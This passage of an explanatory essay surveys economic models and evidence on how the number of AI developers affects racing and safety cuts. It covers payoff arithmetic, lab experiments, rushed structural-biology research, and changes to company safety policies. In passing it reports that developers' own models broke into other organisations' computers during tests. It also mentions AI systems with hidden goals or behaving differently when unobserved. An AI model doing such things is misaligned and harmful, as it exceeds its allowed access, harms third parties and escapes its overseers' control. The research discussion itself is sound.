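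Extra competitors make cooperation harder in a stag hunt because each developer has to trust more rivals. Suppose that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening, and that each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back. If we keep the essay's payoffs but allow more than two developers, a developer does better by holding back if it has three or fewer rivals. With four rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41%, and the developer does slightly better by building. The fourth rival alone changes the decision, because the risk of disaster and each rival's trustworthiness stay the same.

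A moderate improvement in firms' ability to monitor each other can be worse than no improvement or a large one. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which firms are unsure whether their rivals are rational enough to stop. They always race to disaster when trust is low, and may either do so or stop immediately when trust is intermediate. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection removes this problem.

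The dispute also depends on whose payoffs we use. A commenter on the LessWrong essay noted that a leader who hoped AI would let him live almost forever might value winning far more than the essay assumes, which would raise the threshold for holding back. Similarly, an essay in TIME argues that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might. Others think developers misjudge even their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, says going fast isn't clearly good "even selfishly", and *Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks and overestimate the private benefits. If this is right, some developers are racing because of a mistake, and better information about the dangers could slow them down without any agreement between them.

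### What the models leave out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, and found that both sides then become less careful. With $\mu = e = 1$ and two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's safety counts, but 0.25 if both count equally. Each team's precautions now determine only half of the overall safety level if it wins. They also matter if it loses, but an enmity of 1 means that it gains nothing from its rival's success, so this gives it no extra reason to be careful.

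The LessWrong essay's author gets the opposite result in a comment. If the losing developer's misaligned AI could also cause a disaster, holding back might be best whatever the rival does. The results differ because a developer in the essay can choose not to build, which removes one source of danger, while both sides always build in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

A weak newcomer could matter more if developers can cause harm even when they lose the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when countries use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the country that is behind is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, when hostility is high, a wider gap between the two countries makes the race more dangerous. A tenth developer far behind the leader may therefore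 be dangerous itself, even if it has no effect on how careful the leader is.

The basic model also gives each team a single choice, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can respond to each other. Han and colleagues included teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Adding these teams didn't change the thresholds in short races, where a team may already be too far behind to win by the time it responds to an unsafe rival.

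In these models, safety work only slows a team down, which is probably too pessimistic. Customers will pay more for an AI model that reliably follows instructions, so some safety work also helps a company compete. Abraham and colleagues add that a rushed developer might cause minor accidents, and that the public backlash could keep it from taking the lead. The trade-off between safety and speed is likely to be worst for precautions that customers can't see, such as testing whether an AI model behaves differently when nobody is watching.

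The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every developer equally, as Bova and colleagues point out. If most of the harm fell on the developer that caused it, that developer would be more careful than the model predicts. If most of it fell on the public, all the developers would be less careful, even with no new rivals.

New teams in the model also take no resources from the others, although real newcomers may increasingly have to take chips from the leaders. With $\mu = e = 1$ and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to four raises the risk from 50% to 75%. If sharing the same resources also halved every team's capability, $\mu$ would fall to 0.5 and the risk would rise to 87.5%, because differences in capability would be smaller and a cut in safety would be more likely to decide the winner.

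The score in Armstrong and colleagues' model determines which developer finishes first, but not when. In the model, a developer that would have won anyway gains nothing by finishing a year earlier, and a slower race doesn't give safety researchers more time. Researchers can compare these effects using models that include arrival dates, and in some of those models developers have a reason to hurry even without rivals.

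## What happens when developers trade safety against speed?

Several models from 2026 calculate the arrival date and the risk of catastrophe together. In most of them, having a rival makes a developer hurry. Their results differ more on the effect of a third, fourth or tenth rival, largely because the models hold different things fixed when another developer joins.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

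Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into safety moves more slowly and is less likely to reach AGI first, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe if someone builds AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

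In a simplified case, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. With two equal firms, spending 10% more on speed raises a firm's chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. With ten equal firms, it raises the chance from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins, so the gain from speed relative to the expected harm is almost twice as large with ten firms as with two.

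AGI arrives sooner in this model because the firms' work on speed adds up. If advanced AI needs only compute, however, dividing the chips among firms can delay AGI by more than the extra effort speeds it up. Suppose a merged project would put half of its chips into speed, while four equal firms would each put in three-quarters. If compute doubles every six months, the extra effort brings AGI forward by about three and a half months, but splitting the chips delays it by a year, so AGI would arrive later and still be more dangerous.

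### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms expect to lose but race anyway.

To see how this can happen, let $q$ be the conditional risk of doom, $V$ the prize for winning and $D$ a firm's loss in a catastrophe. With $n$ equal firms, each firm's average payoff once someone builds AGI is

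$$\frac{(1-q)V}{n} - qD$$

Suppose the prize and the loss are both 100. With two firms and a 15% risk, each firm's average payoff is 27.5. With six firms and a 20% risk, it is about −7, because each firm has a smaller chance of the prize but still bears the whole loss. If one firm quits, its five rivals carry on and the risk stays at 20%, its average payoff falls to −20, so it stays in the race. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

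This could explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while spending billions on development. But they might do the same if each thought their own company was safer than its rivals, so their behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical size.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, but more dangerous if it is above.

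The reason is easiest to see if risk depends only on how a firm divides its resources between speed and safety. A firm that speeds up is more likely to win, and it also makes AGI arrive sooner. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it sooner, while firms that expect to lose want it later. The date matters less when every firm has more resources, because AGI is coming soon anyway. If two equal firms expect to wait ten years and one speeds up by a tenth, AGI arrives almost six months earlier, but if they expect to wait two years, the difference is only about one month. Extra resources therefore weaken a reason to hurry when there are few firms and a reason to hold back when there are many.

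### The value of a month of delay

Gan's model quantifies the tradeoff between speed and risk during the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety and speed still conflict, because a slower lab has done more months of safety research by the time it reaches each level of capability. In the main calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds.

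Delay also adds risk, because a capable model poses some danger every month it is in use. To compare the two effects, Gan adds up the monthly hazard over the takeoff period. If the total is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. The value of a month, $V$, is how much $H$ falls when slower research lengthens the period by one month. With three racing labs, $H$ is 1.39 and $V$ is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. One more month would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

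Suppose that $N$ labs are equally fast and one of them considers taking a month longer. All the effects below are in proportion to the lab's expected payoff:

- The lab's own research causes $1/N$ of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by $V/N$.
- The lab receives its reward a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, $r$.
- The lab is less likely to win the commercial prize, which costs it $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

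The lab accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying everything by $N$ gives

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

A month of delay is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the right-hand side. If a common rule delayed every lab by a month, the total hazard would fall by the full $V$ and no lab's odds of winning would change. The labs would then gain as a group whenever $V$ exceeded $r$.

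With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points come from harm to others, because a catastrophe caused by one lab destroys what all three would have earned, and each lab ignores the other two's losses. Competition for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points. Adding a lab raises the hurdle because each lab then ignores one more company's losses and has one more rival to take the prize from.

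| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The result is the same with four labs as with five because, in both cases, the labs have already moved all the compute that served customers into research. Under the common rule, the labs do almost no capability research at first, but the takeoff period is only about four times as long because their stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. Most of the benefit requires a long delay. If the rule could add no more than a year, the best version of it would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

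The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose $\kappa$ to match it, so the row for three labs only reproduces that example. The other rows show how the model responds when the number of labs changes, and none of these figures is an estimate of real risk. The model probably also understates the cost of racing, because its labs lose nothing when they take compute away from customers, whereas real companies need the revenue from those customers.

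Changing the value of a head start can have as much effect as changing the number of labs. In the main calibration, a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. If $\kappa$ were half as large, three labs would take 29.4 months with a 49% risk, which is slightly slower and safer than the table's result for two labs.

### How much depends on the assumed danger

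Gan also removes the causes of racing one at a time. If a head start no longer improves a lab's odds of winning, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if labs first count the harm they do to each other, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the head start's advantage then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the harm behaves as though every benefit of speed were three times as large.

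If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less of the gap. Removing it first closes 69% of the gap, and its average share over the two orders of removal falls from 65% to 44%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and ignored harm are enough to make three labs go at least as fast as Gan assumed, even without the contest.

Assuming a lower overall risk makes little difference to how the numbers of labs rank. If we scale down the whole hazard curve so that the risk is 25% with three labs, and choose $\kappa$ again to match the assumed speed, the risk is roughly 15% with two labs and 29% with four.

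The results depend more on how the danger changes when a lab joins. In the main version, five labs working at a given speed are as dangerous in total as two at that speed, so each newcomer makes the existing labs' research less dangerous. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the labs' incentives, but it is hard to believe of real labs. In another version, he keeps the hazard from each lab at its three-lab level, however many labs there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so labs slow down slightly as the fourth and fifth join.

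The labs slow down because a newcomer no longer reduces the danger each lab causes, and because the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab expects to earn. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because the small slowdown doesn't make up for the danger the newcomer brings.

Labs respond to more safety research by racing, which cancels part of its benefit. When Gan makes all three labs give 25% of their compute to safety, they put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. If labs learn a quarter more from each month of safety research, the risk would fall to 63% if they kept their old speed, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up.

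### If labs published everything, or one lab slowed down

In Gan's model, racing labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately. They then share a single frontier and arrive together, so no lab can improve its odds by working faster. Each lab's research also changes the danger and the arrival date by the same proportion for everyone. The labs' payoffs therefore rise and fall together, and they all want the same speed.

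Sharing could make AI arrive sooner in the earlier arithmetic, which held effort fixed. In Gan's model, however, labs that share everything would do less research in response to any work that sharing saved them.

Real releases differ from this ideal. Labs usually publish late, and with the main value of $\kappa$, a four-month delay would give a lab about 35% better odds against each rival. Labs also keep some research private, which restores the reason to race. Foreign developers, whom the model omits, can also read whatever is published. A company that releases an open-weight model months after training it, without explaining how it was trained, therefore differs greatly from the case in which publication slows the race.

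A single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way, if at all. Whether a small slowdown has any effect on them depends on the number of labs. Suppose that every lab keeps a business worth $B$ if there is no catastrophe, and that the winner also gets a prize $\Pi$. Starting from equal speeds, the rivals slow down only if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

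With two labs, when one slows down, its rival always does too, because the rival is now ahead and has less to gain from more speed. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. If the prize is worth less than that, the rivals speed up if they can, because they are still competing with each other and each now has a better chance at the prize. Gan's main calibration sets the ratio at exactly 3, so two labs would slow each other down, while three would not react to a small change.

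The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more encouraging about restraint. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Both models suggest that a promise has to be credible. In Gan's model, a lab moving at the common rule's pace gains from breaking a voluntary promise, because another month of delay is worth 0.25% and the lab would need 8.3% to justify waiting.

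### Can two rivals pace themselves?

The firms in these models choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead speed up, pause and respond to each other at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate $g$, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Once they exceed that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

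A firm's profits rise with its own capability, at a rate $\alpha$, and fall with its rival's, at a smaller rate $\beta$. If both race, their profits grow by $\alpha - \beta$. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by only $g(\alpha - \beta)$ but they face no danger. In the simplest case, with a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the safe level, both do better by keeping pace if

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

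For example, if racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety research advances at half of top speed, the hazard has to be above 10% a year, or above 4% if safety research advances at 80% of top speed.

When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. When the hazard is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. If two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by pausing alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. But a leader that pauses reduces the danger until its rival catches up, and if the hazard is high enough, this is worth the lost profit.

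In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a leader that breaks away gains only a brief advantage. Secrecy makes this equilibrium harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Faster safety research helps, but two firms that expected each other to race might still do so even if safety research advanced almost as fast as capability could.

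Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both equally. As a simplified example, suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever deploys it, that winning without a catastrophe is worth 100, and that a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 1,000. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of $70 - 300 = -230$, compared with $-300$ for letting the rival deploy first. If a catastrophe lowered payoffs by 10,000, both options would be far worse, but deploying first would still be better by 70.

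The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision to deploy, because the player suffers it either way. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In the simplified version, players deploy even when the expected value is negative. It is negative above a 9% risk if the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, and above a 1% risk if the loss is 10,000.

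The cancellation occurs only if each player believes that its rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends this assumption by modelling a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause, watch each other and resume, so a larger danger can stop them from racing. Real developers have done all three with training and releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the race so far. Tan's model would fit better if a single deployment could settle the contest.

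The first-mover advantage doesn't have to be extreme for firms to release early. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary draft that hasn't been peer reviewed, models two firms whose systems get better and safer the longer they develop them. In an example with invented rates of improvement and discounting, a firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years. If the first to release gets 60% of the market and the second 40%, each firm would rather release after about nine months than let the other go first. Qi argues that every additional firm makes early release more attractive.

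### Why a third competitor might make the others more careful

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that the number of competitors has the opposite effect from the one in the model with a fixed pool of resources, which Polborn co-wrote a year later. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the least restricted technology affects this risk, so a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction.

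Starting from a common level, a player can loosen its restrictions slightly to improve its chance of winning. Let $w$ be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and $d$ the decisiveness of a technological advantage. The player resists the temptation only if each 1% of loosening lowers everyone's chance of survival by at least

$$\frac{d\,w\,(N-1)}{N(N+w)}$$

per cent. With $w = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, this comes to 0.10% for two players, 0.07% for five and 0.04% for ten, so the players tolerate less risk when there are more of them. A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field, while a player that loosens its restrictions still puts its own survival at risk.

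Having two players is worst only if the value of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. If winning is worth three times as much as that harm, three players are worst, and if it is worth eight times as much, four are. The player that values winning most also sets the level for everyone. When a newcomer with $w = 1$ joins two players with $w = 0.5$, the 0.10% rises to 0.17%, and all three become more reckless. A decisive enough technological advantage leads players to drop all restrictions, however small the prize.

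The table compares what happens when another developer joins in each model that allows it.

| Model | What stays the same | Whose technology creates the danger | Effect on each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Whoever builds AGI | Puts a larger share into speed |
| Gan, main version | Each lab's compute, and the industry's total hazard at a given speed | Every lab, in equal parts | Speeds up until it reaches the limit |
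| Gan, hazard fixed per lab | Each lab's compute and its hazard at a given speed | Every lab, and more labs add more | Speeds up to three labs, then slows slightly |
| Polborn | The risk from a given level of restrictions | The least restricted developer | More careful after the second, if the prize is small |

Total risk rises with the number of developers whether they share a fixed pool of chips or each lab brings a full new supply, so the assumption about resources matters less for risk than it first appears. The real situation has so far been between the two, because newcomers have brought some extra chips and taken others from their rivals.

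Polborn's more hopeful result assumes that all developers face the same unknown danger level, so ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. This would be realistic if, for example, they all used the same training method, and it produced hidden goals either in all of their AIs or in none. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten would cause one is about 40%. To keep the total at 5%, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.5%. A slightly weaker temptation to cut corners would probably not reduce risk nearly that much.

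## Do competitors cut safety in practice?

Most race models predict that a developer with close rivals will take more risks. AI companies publish too little about their safety work for anyone to test this directly, so the best-controlled evidence comes from volunteers who played a simple race for money and from biologists who competed to publish first. The companies' own conduct is more relevant but much harder to interpret.

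### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company in a race against one other person. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for safe development. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 points, compared with 0.6.

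From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

The table shows what two players would earn on average if both always made the same choice, and how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

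| Maximum setback risk | Points if both are always safe | Points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made it far worse for both players to be unsafe, yet people were unsafe just as often. The researchers had predicted a difference before they collected the data. They had also expected that people who took more risks in a separate gambling task would take more in the race, but found no sign of that.

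One possible explanation is that the game rewards an occasional risk at every level. A single unsafe choice wins the whole prize against a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous version, and raises a player's average from 59 to 99 points.

The higher rate in the 10% version is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing the first results and recruited its players later. About 69% of these players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

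The rival's last move seemed to matter more. Suppose a player who had just been safe had a 50% chance of being unsafe next if the rival had also been safe. In one of the main analyses, that chance rose to about 65% if the rival had been unsafe. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, it rose only to 57%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to be unsafe.

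The effect in the paper's title is less certain still. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Players get ahead by being unsafe, so their position partly reflects how reckless they already were. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

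The rules also encourage players who are behind to play unsafely. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so an unsafe player who never catches up keeps the extra points from each round and risks nothing. An AI company that is behind may face similar incentives if it expects to fail anyway, but not if it has a profitable business that a serious accident would destroy.

Every race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had exactly two players, so the results don't show how careful people would have been with no rival, or whether they would have been more reckless with four rivals than with one.

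### The same race with up to five companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game and extended it to races with three, four and five companies. In the larger races, copies of the same model ran all the companies. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models made the unsafe choice. The last two columns show what each company earns per round, before the final prize, if all companies make the same choice.

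| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Points if all are safe | Points if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies rose. Pham and colleagues do not attribute the changes they saw to the number of companies, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Companies share each round's income, so with five companies, being safe loses money even when all of them do it. The sample was also small, with ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

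GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 54% of the first five rounds of two-company races and much more often in three-company races. This increase can't be confidently attributed to the third company, because the two-company races came from a separate set of runs that the researchers did not match to the larger races. GPT-5-nano's rate was about the same with two companies (17%) as with three (16%).

Some of the models probably also did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they showed it the arithmetic for each choice, its rate of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the game was the same.

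The models' instructions affected their choices much more than anything in the race did. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the executive they were playing, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If AI companies ever delegate such decisions to models, the wording of the instructions may matter more than the number of rivals. These races are of little use for predicting what human executives will do.

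The human results test the theory better. According to Pham and colleagues, a model in which players gradually adopt the most successful strategies predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% of the time when it is 90%. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both cases. The sharp thresholds in the earlier sections' race models may predict behaviour just as poorly, even if they describe the incentives correctly.

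### Rushed research in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied competition among structural biologists, whose careers were at stake. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the structure. It also gives standard measures of quality, such as how detailed the data are and how well the structure fits data that the team set aside for checking. Researchers can therefore judge the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

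Some proteins are more attractive to work on, for example because they are linked to a disease. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite work on it in the first three years. They based the predictions on facts scientists would have known at the start, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The predictions were rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in how papers ranked by citations.

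The study counted two teams as racing if the second had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public. This definition misses rivals who gave up early, but it ensures that both teams were working at the same time.

The main comparison covers about 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, and sets proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) against proteins near the bottom (the 10th):

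- About 6% of low-potential proteins were in a race, and the figure for high-potential proteins was nearly four percentage points higher.
- Teams finished high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11%.
- The quality of high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is like falling from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

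When Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist, the gap in quality was still about half a standard deviation, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because important proteins attract careless scientists. Difficulty also seems to explain little of the gap, since adjusting for the proteins' size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced it by only about a tenth.

A group of publicly funded laboratories provides a better check on both explanations. Their job was to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain from being first. The quality of their structures also fell as a protein's potential rose, but less steeply than at other laboratories. If difficulty alone explained the decline, it should have been similar in both groups.

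Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence that competition itself causes the rushing, and it covers several scientific fields. However, what researchers say in a survey may differ from what they do in the laboratory.

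The time a team takes is a poor measure of its care. The publicly funded laboratories finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. Their structures also scored better on average, though they were simpler. Similarly, AI companies may test a model faster because they have become less careful or because they have automated the tests.

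Competitors can also overestimate the threat from their rivals. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes Hill and Stein's survey of 877 structural biologists, who put their chance of losing a race to publish at 27%, when it was actually 3%. They expected the loser's paper to get 59% fewer citations, but it actually got 21% fewer. Multiplying the chance of losing by the drop in citations gives an expected loss of about 16% by the scientists' estimates, compared with a true figure of about 0.6%.

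### How far does this carry over to AI?

Like these laboratories, AI developers can't see how far a rival has got with unreleased work, gain from announcing first, and need time to work carefully. An AI executive who overestimated a rival's progress as badly as the biologists did would cut far more testing than the competition justified.

The biologists rushed even though Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. AI developers may therefore feel pressure to hurry even if the lead keeps changing and nobody wins outright.

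Two differences suggest that AI developers would cut more corners than structural biologists do. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, whereas customers can't easily check how safe an AI model is. And a biologist can avoid a crowded race by choosing another protein, while the leading AI companies are all trying to build much the same thing. A third difference suggests that AI developers would cut fewer corners. A company with paying customers can lose business or face lawsuits over a dangerous product, whereas a biologist loses little from a slightly less precise structure.

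The largest difference is that some AI mistakes can't be repaired. Other teams later redid many of the rushed structures, and Hill and Stein found that this eventually recovered most of the lost quality. They estimate that the repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. An AI company can likewise fix many faults in its next model, but no later model can undo the theft of a dangerous system or a permanent loss of control over one.

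The study is also better evidence about the effect of having one rival than of having many. Most proteins have one team working on them, and those in a race usually have two, so the comparison is closer to going from one AI developer to two than from five to nine.

### Where AI companies have loosened their rules

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was an unusually visible case of a newcomer affecting an established company. Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". An earlier release leaves less time for testing, though it doesn't necessarily reduce how much testing is done.

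In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, after previously allowing months. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

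Both accounts could be true. Leading models now typically keep first place for only about seven weeks, so a company that tested for six months would usually release a model that rivals had already passed. But companies also release models more often now, and each differs less from the last, so each may need less testing than GPT-4 did.

That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle severe risks. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

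Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception. The company reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would add little to a serious danger that another developer was already creating. Several companies could follow this reasoning at once and together add a lot to the danger.

Under such clauses, the least careful developer can affect everyone's standards, so the number of developers matters even if most are responsible. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards. A company with two rivals then has a 19% chance of being allowed to use its exception in a given year. With eight rivals, the chance is 57%.

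Anthropic went further in February 2026 by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic was tied with OpenAI in late November 2026, so it had no obvious lead to use for safety.

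One defence of the change is that if a company pauses alone and its rivals carry on, the world may get equally dangerous AI from someone less careful. Another is that a promise the company would have broken under pressure is worth little, and may mislead governments into thinking the problem is under control. But anyone who makes these arguments accepts that competition limits how careful even a company founded to be careful can be.

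Companies' written rules are an imperfect guide to what they do. Neither company was far ahead in the summer of 2026, but both paused some of their training after their own models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Direct evidence of danger seems to have influenced them more than competition did, at least for a few weeks.

Some employees of AI companies, who see more than outsiders do, think the companies invest too little in safety. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that Jon Benton, who had just left Anthropic, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". People who resign in protest are not a representative sample, but they have usually given up pay and influence to speak out.

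### Where rivals have raised standards

Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three policies name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model approaches them. Anthropic calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top".

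Governments were also pushing companies to adopt such frameworks, though. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and a California law has since made them compulsory for the largest developers. The first three frameworks are therefore better evidence of voluntary copying than the later ones, but even they appeared while governments were asking companies for safety policies. Publishing a framework also costs a company much less than delaying a profitable model.

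Companies have also shared some of their safety research. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta helped write a joint paper on monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. They urged developers to preserve this reasoning because it can let people notice harmful plans. A company that publishes such work makes safety easier for its rivals, although in Gan's model, labs that learn more from safety research use part of the benefit to go faster.

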